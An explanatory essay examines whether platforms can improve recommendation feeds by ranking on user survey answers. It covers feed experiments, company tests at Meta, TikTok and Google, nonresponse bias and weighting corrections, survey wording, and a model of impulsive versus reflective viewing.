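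Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes another experiment, which assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. The third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters, and more to constructive posts. After the election, people with this feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed.

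That suggests a platform can make a feed less toxic without making it less pleasant, but it doesn't show that people would use the feed more. According to the instructions in the supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Someone who disliked the feed couldn't simply stop using it, as they could on an ordinary platform.

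In the largest experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension gave 9,386 people either the normal ranking of their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up, and others added news or political posts that might appeal to both parties. Across all five, hostility between political camps fell by 0.027 standard deviations, equivalent to narrowing the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 points out of 100.

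Users' reported experiences became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions about the previous two weeks. Most of the decline came from two of the alternative feeds, one that added news from reliable sources and one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. The news feed was also among the best at reducing hostility, a problem many people care about, but a company that judged it by users' reported experience would have rejected it. Adding a direct measure of hostility to the ranking might avoid that, but the company would then have to decide how much worse it would let users' experience become in order to reduce political hostility.

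*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's summary of the experiment, reports no effect on well-being and no detectable change in answers to survey questions inside the feed. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing the whole feed could have larger effects.

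### What company tests can show

The live tests of survey-based ranking come mainly from companies, and many are partly circular. Meta and Kuaishou each trained a model on the answers to a survey question, then reported better answers to the same question. These gains show that the models learned something real, because the answers improved among people watching new videos. But the gains would appear even if the question were a bad one. For example, if viewers rate educational videos highly because they feel they ought to like them, a model trained on those ratings would recommend more such videos, and the ratings would rise even if the viewers were bored and learned nothing.

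A more informative test uses an outcome that the ranking wasn't trained to improve. Facebook's 12 percent drop in misinformation is one example, and the 3.3 percent rise in "worth your time" answers from the dislike model is another. But such outcomes can still be related to how the survey question was chosen. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had experimented with wording to find questions whose answers tracked their existing quality measures. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose another question, whether a post was "good for the world", for this reason. If a company picks a question because high-scoring posts contain little misinformation, a drop in misinformation is the expected result of ranking by the answers.

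Asking people what they want can also change how they judge what they get. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants liked posts more when researchers built the feed from interviews about their preferences. The interviews also seemed to make participants more exacting, perhaps because they had just spelled out what they wanted and didn't want. Most users are never interviewed this way, so they might judge the same feed differently.

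Short trials are another problem. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, far longer than the usual launch test. In one experiment, Facebook ranked a group of users' feeds with fewer quality measures, leaving out mainly those against clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active. A two-week test would have favoured the worse feed. Short tests can hide the benefits of survey-based ranking as well as its harms, and the 15-day trial gives little indication of the effects over a year.

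Companies also choose what to publish. Meta and Kuaishou both announced successes. The results in Facebook's leaked documents are more mixed, and include the well-being result and the barely detectable changes in satisfaction as well as the successful trials. Leaks are selective too, but the people who choose what to leak have different motives from a company's engineers.

Supporters of survey-based ranking can answer the circularity objection by pointing to improvements beyond survey answers. Meta's Reels model slightly reduced violations of the company's content rules, and several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention. If people come back more often months later, it is harder to argue that the model has merely learned to produce flattering answers. This reply is fair, but the platforms also said that not every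 survey had this effect on retention, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for the effect.

The reply about bad content is stronger than the one about retention. Less misinformation is a benefit in itself, however users rate the feed. But people return to a product for many reasons, including habit. Ranking by engagement also increases retention compared with a chronological feed, and Cunningham writes that partisan posts and hate speech often increase it too. If adding survey answers to an engagement-based feed raises retention further, that suggests the answers contain information that clicks and watch time missed, but it can't show whether the people who came back were glad they did.

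## Who answers the surveys, and can the bias be corrected?

About 2 percent of people who see an in-product satisfaction survey answer it. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) report that rate for a large recommender system at Google in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, and Kuaishou's is slightly lower. With so few answers, an estimate of user satisfaction may be imprecise. It may also be wrong if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make the answers more representative.

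### Few answers and unrepresentative answers

If the people who answer a survey are a random sample of viewers, the estimated share who are satisfied has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way with 100 answers, and about 1 point with 10,000. At a response rate of 2 percent, a platform has to show the question 500,000 times to get 10,000 answers, which is easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Imprecision is a bigger problem when engineers want to know about a small group, such as people who watch cooking videos in Polish, or when they train a model that has to learn about many such groups at once.

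The margin of error doesn't cover errors from an unrepresentative sample. In 2021, about 250,000 Facebook users a week answered a survey on whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine. By the end of May, the survey's estimate of the share of US adults vaccinated was 70 percent, while the official figure was 53 percent, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to 'big data paradox,' Harvard researchers say* (2021). Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, calculated that in April the survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. An Axios and Ipsos survey with about 1,000 answers per round was far more accurate, with the official figure inside its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave tablets and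 internet access to people who had none.

### When nonresponse causes bias

The standard formula for nonresponse bias, which Koch and Blohm (2016), in *Nonresponse Bias*, credit to a 2006 paper by the survey methodologist Robert Groves, is:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

The bias in a survey's average score equals the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the gap between their average and that of the people who did, because the true average weights the two groups by size. At a response rate of 2 percent, the bias is 98 percent of the gap. If the gap is zero, there is no bias, however few people answer. If the gap is 20 points, raising the response rate to 20 percent would still leave a bias of 16 points unless the gap also shrank.

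A low response rate makes a large bias possible but doesn't prove one exists. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the size of the bias. It also describes two US surveys with response rates of 25 and 50 percent, in which 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable. Even a response rate close to that of in-product surveys can produce little visible bias. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) draws on a survey emailed to 131,672 researchers, of whom 3.33 percent completed it. Their grant and publication records were much like those of the researchers who didn't. The two groups could still have differed in their opinions, which can't be checked against such records.

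The bias also depends on the question. Pew Research Center found that phone polls with low response rates overstated by about 16 points the share of adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organisation in the past year, but showed no such bias on partisanship or religion. The National Research Council describes a similar error in estimates of volunteering, because people who volunteer also answer surveys more often. Satisfaction surveys could easily have the same problem, since people who like an app may be more willing to answer its survey as a favour.

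### Do satisfied users answer more often?

Suppose 10,000 people see a survey and half of them are satisfied. Satisfied users answer 3 percent of the time and dissatisfied users 1 percent.

| | People | Chance of answering | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 5,000 | 3% | 150 |
| Dissatisfied | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |

Of the 200 answers, 150 are positive, so the survey shows 75 percent satisfaction when the true figure is 50 percent. Among the 9,800 people who didn't answer, 49.5 percent are satisfied, and the formula gives the same error: 0.98 × (75 − 49.5) = 25 points. Asking a hundred times as many people would still give 75 percent, with a margin of error of only 0.6 points. Very little selection is needed to cause this error, since the correlation between being satisfied and answering is only 0.07 across the 10,000 people.

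Christakopoulou and colleagues divided survey data from Google's system by satisfaction score and found that groups with higher scores had higher response rates. They conclude that people are more likely to answer when they are satisfied. However, nobody knows the scores of people who didn't answer, so the analysis has to compare groups. It shows that the kinds of users or items with high average scores also get more answers. It is weaker evidence that, among similar viewers of the same item, the satisfied ones answer more.

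They also remark that users tend to answer only when they feel strongly, so surveys would attract angry viewers as well as delighted ones. The pattern is clearer in product reviews. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, examined more than four million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. Products typically had many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. They then asked 66 students to review the same music CD, which they gave them, and 60 did. On Amazon, more than 60 percent of the CD's reviews gave it one star or five, but only about 10 percent of the students' reviews did. The average rating was 3.54 on Amazon and 3.12 among the students.

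Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to two kinds of self-selection. People mostly buy products they expect to like, and buyers with moderate opinions don't write reviews. The experiment covered a single CD, and the students hadn't chosen to buy it, so differences in taste between students and buyers may explain part of the gap. But the pattern is very common on review sites. Columbia Business School's *Why Online Reviews Are Mainly Positive and Often Do Not Reflect* reports on research covering hundreds of millions of reviews, many of them extreme and most of them positive.

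An in-product survey avoids some of this because the platform decides whom to ask. But it asks people only about items they chose to watch, and viewers with mild opinions can still ignore it. If delighted and angry viewers are equally keen to answer, the average rating may be about right while opinion looks more divided than it is.

### How weighting works

Platforms have tried to correct the bias with inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer by the inverse of the person's estimated chance of answering (their propensity). An answer from someone with a 1 percent chance counts 100 times, because about 99 similar people didn't answer.

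In this example, heavy users are more satisfied than light users and also answer more often, but within each group satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to answer.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who see the survey | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Share truly satisfied | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of answering | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Answers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
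| "Satisfied" answers | 120 | 10 | 130 (65%) |
| Weight of each answer | 33.3 | 100 | |
| "Satisfied" answers after weighting | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| All answers after weighting | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The raw survey shows 65 percent satisfaction. After weighting, 5,000 of 10,000 answers are positive, which is the true 50 percent.

The method fails in the earlier example, where satisfaction determined who answered and nothing the platform could observe predicted satisfaction. The best available estimate of each user's propensity to answer is then 2 percent, so every answer gets a weight of 50 and the estimated satisfaction rate stays at 75 percent. No other analysis of the same data would help. If 75 percent of users were satisfied and everyone answered 2 percent of the time, the platform would expect the same 150 positive answers, 50 negative answers and 9,800 people who didn't answer.

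Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because a few answers carry much of the total weight. By a standard approximation, the 200 weighted answers in the table are only as informative as 150 equally weighted ones. If light users had answered 0.1 percent of the time, the platform would have had five answers from them, each counting 1,000 times, and its 155 answers would have been only as informative as about 19 equally weighted ones. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists this loss of precision as one of the method's two main difficulties in recommender systems, along with its heavy dependence on accurate propensities.

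### Google's two-headed model

Christakopoulou and colleagues describe the bias with a causal diagram. A user who sees a survey decides whether to answer, and the platform receives a score only if they do. Hidden factors affect both the decision and the score. For example, a jazz lover may be more likely to answer a question about a jazz concert and more likely to rate it highly. If Google could force everyone to answer, these factors would no longer affect who responds, and the scores would represent all users. Since it can't, the researchers turned to weighting.

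Their model has a shared base and two branches, or heads. The base takes in the usual information about the user, the item and the context. One head predicts the satisfaction score and learns only from surveys that people answered. The other predicts whether the person will answer at all, and learns from every survey shown. Its prediction, *p̂*, sets the weights in the satisfaction head's loss:

satisfaction loss = sum over all answers of (1 / *p̂*) × (loss on that answer)

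The response head has an ordinary cross-entropy loss, and training reduces the sum of the two losses.

The response head initially had trouble learning because 98 of every 100 surveys went unanswered. The engineers got better results by discarding most of the unanswered surveys, so that it trained on equal numbers of answered and unanswered ones. They then rescaled its predictions to match the true response rates.

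They also clipped the weights so that a few answers wouldn't dominate. Users in the lowest quarter of predicted response rates got the weight of a user at the 25th percentile, and users in the highest quarter got the weight of a user at the 75th. Clipping brings back some of the bias. In the table above, capping the weights at 50 would raise the satisfaction estimate from 50 percent to 60 percent.

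In offline tests, the new model predicted scores better than an unweighted one for people unlikely to answer, and no worse for those likely to answer. In a live test, the researchers sorted users into random buckets, calculated each bucket's response rate, and compared the two models at six levels of response. With the new model, unsatisfying engagement fell significantly overall, and it fell most where response rates were lowest, below 0.84 percent. It also fell at almost all the other levels, but rose slightly at the highest, where people answered between 2.6 and 4.8 percent of surveys.

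This is good evidence that weighting improved the product, but the paper doesn't define "unsatisfying engagement". If that measure came from survey answers, it excludes people who never answer. Some of the differences in response rate between random buckets may also be due to chance, so the overall result is more reliable than the pattern across the six levels.

The slight loss among frequent answerers makes sense because, when a model can't fit everyone well, weighting makes it fit rare answerers better and frequent ones somewhat worse. Weighting changes a model's predictions mainly in that situation, though it also corrects the overall average. In the heavy-and-light example, a model given each user's group would learn to predict 80 percent satisfaction for heavy users and 20 percent for the others without any weighting, because the answers within each group are representative.

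### TikTok's survey-submission model

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe a similar correction at TikTok. The company shows two kinds of survey in its main feed. One asks whether the user liked a recent video, and the other asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. TikTok uses the predicted answers partly to keep unwanted videos out of the feed.

A separate "survey-submit" model estimates the chance that a user who sees a survey will submit an answer, and TikTok weights each answer by the inverse of that chance. One of the model's most important inputs is the number of surveys the user has submitted before. Google's researchers linked users' likelihood of responding to their satisfaction, whereas Yu and colleagues mostly describe some users as keener than others to fill out surveys. Keener users may also differ from the rest in how sensitive they are to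 problems with a video.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. TikTok tested the weighting on its original model and on an improved one that made better use of the user's language, region and device.

| Survey | Original model | Original, weighted | Improved model | Improved, weighted |
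|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.7416 | 0.7664 | 0.7720 | 0.7722 |
| Sexual content | 0.7531 | 0.7808 | 0.7956 | 0.7966 |
| Inappropriate content | 0.7846 | 0.7963 | 0.8040 | 0.8061 |

Weighting helped the original model considerably but barely helped the improved one. That fits the idea that weighting mainly compensates for what a model fails to learn about its users. If so, a platform may get most of the benefit of weighting by building a better satisfaction model.

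Weighting the original model raised the AUC for the satisfaction survey from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of users least likely to answer. The method is meant to help these users, but they also gave the fewest answers, and the paper gives no margins of error.

In live tests, the share of survey answers reporting sexual content fell by 1.44 percent, and the share calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.53 percent. When Yu and colleagues recalculated the result for sexual content, weighting the test answers by the survey-submit model, the fall was 3.9 percent, which they take as further support for the method. But the same model supplied the weights for training, so an error in it would affect both the training and the recalculated result.

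After TikTok launched the whole system, reports of videos fell by 1.75 percent and dislikes by 2.57 percent. These figures are more independent because they don't come from surveys, although people who report or dislike videos are self-selected too. The declines reflect the survey predictions and other improvements as well as the weighting.

### What weighting leaves uncorrected

Christakopoulou and colleagues write that the estimate becomes unbiased when the propensities are accurate. This also requires that, among people with the same model inputs, those who answer are as satisfied as those who don't. In the example where weighting failed, a predicted response rate of 2 percent for everyone was as accurate as the available data allowed, but the estimate was still 25 points too high.

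Surveys that researchers can check against the truth suggest that this condition often fails. The Facebook vaccine survey weighted its answers by age, gender and state, among other things. A large Census Bureau survey also weighted by education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. People who do volunteer work answer more surveys even within the same demographic group, so demographic weights can't remove that error. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, linked a labour market survey to administrative records for the whole population, so they could compare people who took part with people who didn't. The two groups differed greatly, even after the researchers corrected for observed characteristics.

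A platform knows far more about its users than a pollster does. It can weight responses by what people watched, how long they stayed and how often they answered before, which may be more closely related to satisfaction than age or gender. But platforms still predict satisfaction poorly. Their models leave most of the variation in it unexplained, and any of that unexplained variation could affect who answers.

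Offline tests can't detect this failure because they compare predictions with the answers people gave. In the same example, a model that predicted 75 percent satisfaction would match new survey answers perfectly. TikTok's AUC figures have this limitation too.

How much the remaining bias matters depends on what the platform does with the answers. If it reports the percentage of viewers who are satisfied, the figure will be wrong. If it only ranks videos by satisfaction, a bias that is the same for every video is harmless. Suppose 60 percent of viewers are satisfied with video A and 50 percent with video B, and satisfied viewers of both are three times as likely to answer as other viewers. The survey would show 82 percent for A and 75 percent for B, which is the right order. But if only B's satisfied viewers were three times as likely to answer, the survey would show 60 percent for A and 75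 percent for B, and the platform would rank B above A.

Engineers can also work out how much a result depends on an assumption they can't test. This table shows the true satisfaction behind a survey result of 75 percent.

| How many times as likely satisfied users are to answer | True share satisfied |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 38% |

Lafférs and colleagues (2026) applied a more formal version to a US election survey in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*. The estimated correlation between reluctance to respond and the answer ranged from about zero to 0.5. They present the corrected life satisfaction figures to illustrate how sensitive the results are, not as final estimates.

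### Reaching people who don't answer

A platform can get better evidence by changing how it asks. The most direct method is to pick a random sample of the people who ignored the survey and try harder to get their answers. Suppose that, in the first example, the platform follows up with a random 200 of the 9,800 people who didn't answer, and all of them respond. About 99 of them, or 49.5 percent, will be satisfied. Weighting each group's satisfaction rate by its share of users gives 0.02 × 75 percent + 0.98 × 49.5 percent, or about 50 percent, which is the true figure.

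The follow-up itself needs a high response rate. If satisfied people were again three times as likely to answer, it would find about 75 percent satisfied and seem to confirm the original survey. Koch and Blohm call this the fundamental problem with such studies. The National Research Council adds that they tend to be expensive. They also lose some precision because a small follow-up sample has to represent nearly everyone.

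Reminders are a cheaper way to estimate nonresponse bias. In *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses*, Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024) propose recording every request and whether the person had answered by then. Suppose 2 percent of people answer the first request, and 75 percent of them are satisfied. After a reminder, the total who have answered rises to 3 percent, and 70 percent of them are satisfied. The satisfaction rate among those who answered only after the reminder is therefore (3 × 70 − 2 × 75) / (3 − 2) = 60 percent. The decline suggests that people who still haven't answered are even less satisfied, but they make up 97 percent of the total, so any estimate for the whole audience is mostly extrapolation.

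Harris and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data modeled on a Norwegian survey for which the true averages were known. Its margins of error included the true average for five of six questions, whereas the raw averages were significantly wrong on all six. The method assumes that reminders don't influence people's answers and that their opinions stay the same between requests. These assumptions are more plausible for a user-level survey about the whole product than for a question about a video someone watched days earlier.

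Dutz and colleagues recommend randomly varying the incentive to answer, which platforms are especially well placed to do. For example, a platform could offer a small reward to a random half of the people it surveys. Random assignment makes the two halves alike, so if the reward doesn't influence what people say, any systematic difference in their average answers must come from who chose to respond. Suppose the reward raised the response rate from 3 to 4 percent among satisfied users and from 1 to 3 percent among dissatisfied users. Measured satisfaction would fall from 75 to 57 percent, and the platform would know that its usual survey was biased. Dutz and colleagues also used random incentives to estimate the size of the bias, and their estimates were closer to the truth than those from existing methods.

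This only works if the incentive changes how many people respond. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), rewards and reminders together raised the completion rate of a survey of researchers from about 1.9 to 4.5 percent, with reminders having a much larger effect than rewards. In the survey used in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025), randomly varying the title, an advance postcard and the visibility of a cash gift had no detectable effect on who responded. The researchers instead corrected the bias using records of repeated contact attempts.

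Persuading reluctant people to answer can also lower the quality of the answers. The National Research Council cites a study of two US household surveys in which, on some measures, people who were less likely to respond gave poorer data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some TikTok users may answer at random. Weighting makes this problem worse because it counts reluctant people's answers most.

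A platform could also recruit a small random panel, pay its members to rate much of what they see, and compare the results with its ordinary survey. As the vaccine surveys showed, 1,000 carefully recruited people can give a more accurate estimate than 250,000 who chose to respond. Some people would refuse to join, and those who joined might watch differently because they knew they would be rating things. But the platform would have a record of what the people who refused had watched, liked and skipped, so it could at least check whether their behaviour differed from the panel's.

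## Do the answers measure what the designers want to know?

Even if every viewer answered every survey, the results would depend on how the platform phrased the question. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that asking users whether a post makes them angry often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger other people. They said the same of asking users whether they like a post and asking whether it is good for the world.

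Survey researchers have long used indirect questions, such as how other people would react, because respondents may not admit to a reaction that embarrasses them. But asking about other people changes what the answer measures. Someone who isn't bothered by a post about immigration may still expect it to infuriate others. Designers who want to spare users anger need to know how those users felt, while designers who want fewer fights in the comments may learn more from users' guesses about others.

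### Crowded scales and careless answers

The answer options matter too, because answers on five-point scales cluster at 4 and 5. Cunningham and colleagues describe "worth your time" as a low bar that doesn't effectively separate posts that were somewhat worth people's time from posts that were very much worth it. A funny ten-second clip takes up almost none of the viewer's time, so it can pass as easily as a documentary the viewer will remember for years. If 95 of 100 posts pass, the platform learns which five failed but not how to rank the rest.

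One remedy is to offer more positive options. A YouTube survey from around 2018 had the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) reports a randomised trial of a similar idea on an online labour market, where clients rate freelancers after each job. Scales with mostly positive phrases made high ratings less automatic and the ratings substantially more informative. A video platform could gain less, because clients may have reasons to be generous to someone they hired that viewers don't have when rating videos. A platform also learns little about bad videos from such a scale, because dull ones and upsetting ones both get rated "not good".

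Platforms can also ask for comparisons. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes asking people whether they preferred a viral post to another post. Facebook would then show the viral post lower in feeds if enough people preferred the alternatives. This was meant to catch posts such as hoaxes, which drew many comments and reshares although people said they didn't want to see them. Comparisons prevent answers from crowding at the top of the scale, since a person can't prefer both posts, but they don't show whether either post was worth seeing.

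People may also answer carelessly. Survey researchers call it satisficing when people settle for an adequate answer instead of working out the best one. Suppose a fifth of viewers tap the first option without reading it. If that option is always "completely", a fifth of the answers will be praise that doesn't reflect what viewers thought of the video. Reversing the scale for a random half of viewers splits those taps between praise and criticism, which removes the bias but not the noise. People may also tend to say yes whatever the question, which is called agreement bias. "Was this video worth your time?" is more likely to get a yes than a question that mentions both possibilities.

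People in different countries also use rating scales differently, with some choosing the extremes more often. A platform that compares average satisfaction between countries may mistake these habits for differences in opinion. Ranking is less vulnerable, because adding half a point to all of one viewer's predicted ratings leaves the order of their videos unchanged. But if a platform uses a fixed cutoff, such as boosting every video with a predicted rating above 4, viewers in countries where people rate generously will get more boosted videos.

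### Meta's "likely to return" question

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared three questions directly in *Retentive Relevance*. They surveyed viewers of recommended videos on a large social media platform in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

| Question | Options | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the viewer is to come back to the platform for "more posts like this" | Very likely to very unlikely | 63,708 |
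| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | A great deal to not at all | 58,872 |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | Completely to not at all | 76,263 |

Each question appeared in a separate survey right after a randomly chosen video, including videos people had skipped. The researchers randomised the order of the options and weighted the answers for nonresponse. They also checked translations by translating them back into the original language, which can catch changes in meaning but not a country's tendency to rate generously. Before launch, they interviewed eight people, all in the United States, about how they understood the return question. Seven consistently distinguished it from the other two questions.

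To see how far the questions overlapped, the researchers averaged each person's answers within a type of content and correlated the averages. Answers to the return question correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest matching. For motivational, educational and DIY videos, the correlation was stronger with "worth your time" (0.69, against 0.55 for interest matching). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it was stronger with interest matching (0.65, against 0.51). The researchers conclude that the questions measure related but distinct things. Some of the overlap could come from rating habits, though, since a person who taps the top option on every survey raises all these correlations.

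The main test was whether a person's answer about one video helped predict if they would come back the next day. The baseline model already included 28 days of past engagement, the person's activity that day, their interactions with the video, and information about the content and the user. Bakhshi and colleagues added one survey answer at a time. The table gives the accuracy of the predictions, with AUC in brackets.

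| Information in the model | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 78.0% (0.830) | 73.0% (0.630) |
| With "likely to return" | 83.0% (0.860) | 76.0% (0.700) |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% (0.828) | 73.2% (0.632) |
| With interest matching | 78.2% (0.838) | 73.1% (0.635) |

Only the return question made a statistically significant difference. Among users with little history, a "very likely" answer raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

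Meta then trained a model to predict the answers. It treated the two "likely" options as positive and the two "unlikely" ones as negative, and dropped neutral answers because including them made the model worse at separating the two. The ranking boosted videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 and demoted those below 0.38. A 14-day A/B test produced these changes:

| Outcome | Change, with 95% margin of error |
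|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% ± 0.026 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% ± 0.085 |
| Like rate | +0.169% ± 0.100 |
| Communication activity | +0.052% ± 0.039 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% ± 1.3 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% ± 0.095 |
| Reported content | −1.36% ± 0.11 |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825% ± 0.075 |

The paper labels these changes as both percentages and percentage points. Percentages make more sense, because sessions per user is a count. On that reading, the new ranking added about three sessions for every 10,000, and the fall in complaints was much larger.

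### A better measure of value, or a better predictor of return?

Bakhshi and colleagues see the return question as a way to align users' interests with the company's growth. The fall in complaints supports this view, since a model that merely kept people hooked would not obviously reduce reports and "not interested" taps. However, the model's inputs included signs of negative feedback, so it might have demoted some of the same videos without any survey answers.

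The prediction results are weaker evidence that the question measures value, because the question is about the same behaviour the model has to predict. Someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" after almost any video. The baseline's 28 days of history should capture much of that habit, but people also know things that aren't in the logs, such as that they are about to go on holiday or delete the app. Answers that reflect this knowledge help predict whether people will return, but don't show how much they valued the video. A ranking system has to estimate which of two videos the same person would value more, and the test didn't isolate that.

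The comparison also doesn't show that "worth your time" is a bad question. If the two questions overlap considerably but only the return question improves the prediction, the improvement probably comes from the part of its answer that isn't about whether the video was worth watching. The answer scales may also explain some of the difference, because the return question's scale ran from negative to positive with a neutral middle, while the other two ran from nothing to a lot.

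A question can also fail this test and still be useful for ranking. Meta reported retention gains from every use of its interest-matching model on Reels, even though interest answers didn't significantly improve next-day predictions in the 18-country study. Changing the ranking of hundreds of videos may affect whether people come back, even if an answer about one video does little to predict what they do the next day. Staff at the workshop said the link between survey predictions and retention depended on the wording and on how the platform defined retention, for example as views or sessions. The A/B test can't show which question is best for ranking, because it didn't include a version that used "worth your time" or interest matching.

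Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day predictions and a 14-day test don't establish longer-term value to users. They also note that a question about a single video doesn't cover the rest of the session. A viewer can spend an evening on videos that each seemed worth watching and still regret it.

### Judgements in the moment and on reflection

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain that kind of regret with a mathematical model. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

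The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and takes the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each video, it wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, it would like to leave, but the impulsive self keeps watching as long as each video appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*. The authors call this quality "moreishness". On average:

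videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the videos the reflective self wants, and the second covers the unwanted ones that follow. *v* is the average value of a wanted video, and *W* is the value of doing something else. An unwanted video has no value, so the user loses *W* by watching it.

For example, if *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, the reflective self wants five videos on average and gains 2 from each.

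| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Unwanted videos | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the videos become more moreish, engagement rises and the user's benefit falls. In the last row, the reflective self foresees a net loss and stops opening the app. A platform that tracked only session length would seem to be succeeding steadily until the user suddenly left. Long sessions can also be good for people. If nothing were moreish but the reflective self wanted 14 videos, the net value would be 28. The platform couldn't tell this user from the one whose net value was 1 by session length alone.

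A survey can separate these cases only if the reflective self answers it. In the row with 14 videos, about 90 percent appealed to the impulsive self, but the reflective self wanted only five, or 36 percent. The same session could be rated excellent or poor depending on which self responds. Meta's employees have given different reasons for trusting the answers. Gupta valued Facebook's surveys partly because people mostly answer them outside their immediate reaction to a post. Bakhshi and colleagues asked immediately after the video so that the experience and the emotional response were still fresh. Asking then makes the video easier to remember but gives people less time to reconsider.

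Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is misleading, instead of optimising the answers directly. A platform should rely less on engagement if changes that raise it usually lower satisfaction, but can make more use of its plentiful behavioural data if the two rise together. In surveys taken after whole sessions, satisfaction that rises with session length and then falls suggests content that is valuable but also moreish.

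A platform could also ask people how much time they had wanted to spend and compare that with how much they did spend. In the 14-video example, the difference would reveal the nine unwanted videos. But reducing that difference to zero would be a poor goal, because people who never open the app have no unwanted use either. Some platforms ask about the last session at the start of the next one, which gives people time to reflect, but anyone who regretted the session enough to quit the app won't see the question.

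The model also helps with the debate over Meta's return question. The reflective self chooses to open the app, so returning is better evidence of value than staying. But the user in the table keeps returning as the net value drops from 10 to 1, and stops only when it falls below zero. A user's return therefore shows that the app is better than the alternative, but not by how much. The number of users who return is more informative, because people with better things to do leave first.

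Real return visits are also less deliberate than the model assumes. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a video embedded on another site can draw people in before they reflect on whether to return, and that their model leaves out how habits form. Meta's question has a related weakness. It is about what people expect to do, so someone who regrets scrolling every night can honestly answer "very likely".

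### Choosing the question

Someone has to decide which judgement the platform wants from users, and a company that chooses a wording because the answers match its existing quality measures doesn't start from what users value. Former employees say Facebook chose "good for the world" this way, because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues repeat this claim from an earlier article by Cunningham, so their report is not independent confirmation. But a 2020 internal document does describe the question as "meant to support demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences", so Facebook had a use for the answers in mind.

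There is a good argument for choosing questions this way. A satisfaction question won't catch false videos that their fans enjoy, so YouTube relies on human evaluators for those. Asking users whether a post is good for the world gives them some say in the decision, and if their answers agree with expert ratings, each gives the other some support.

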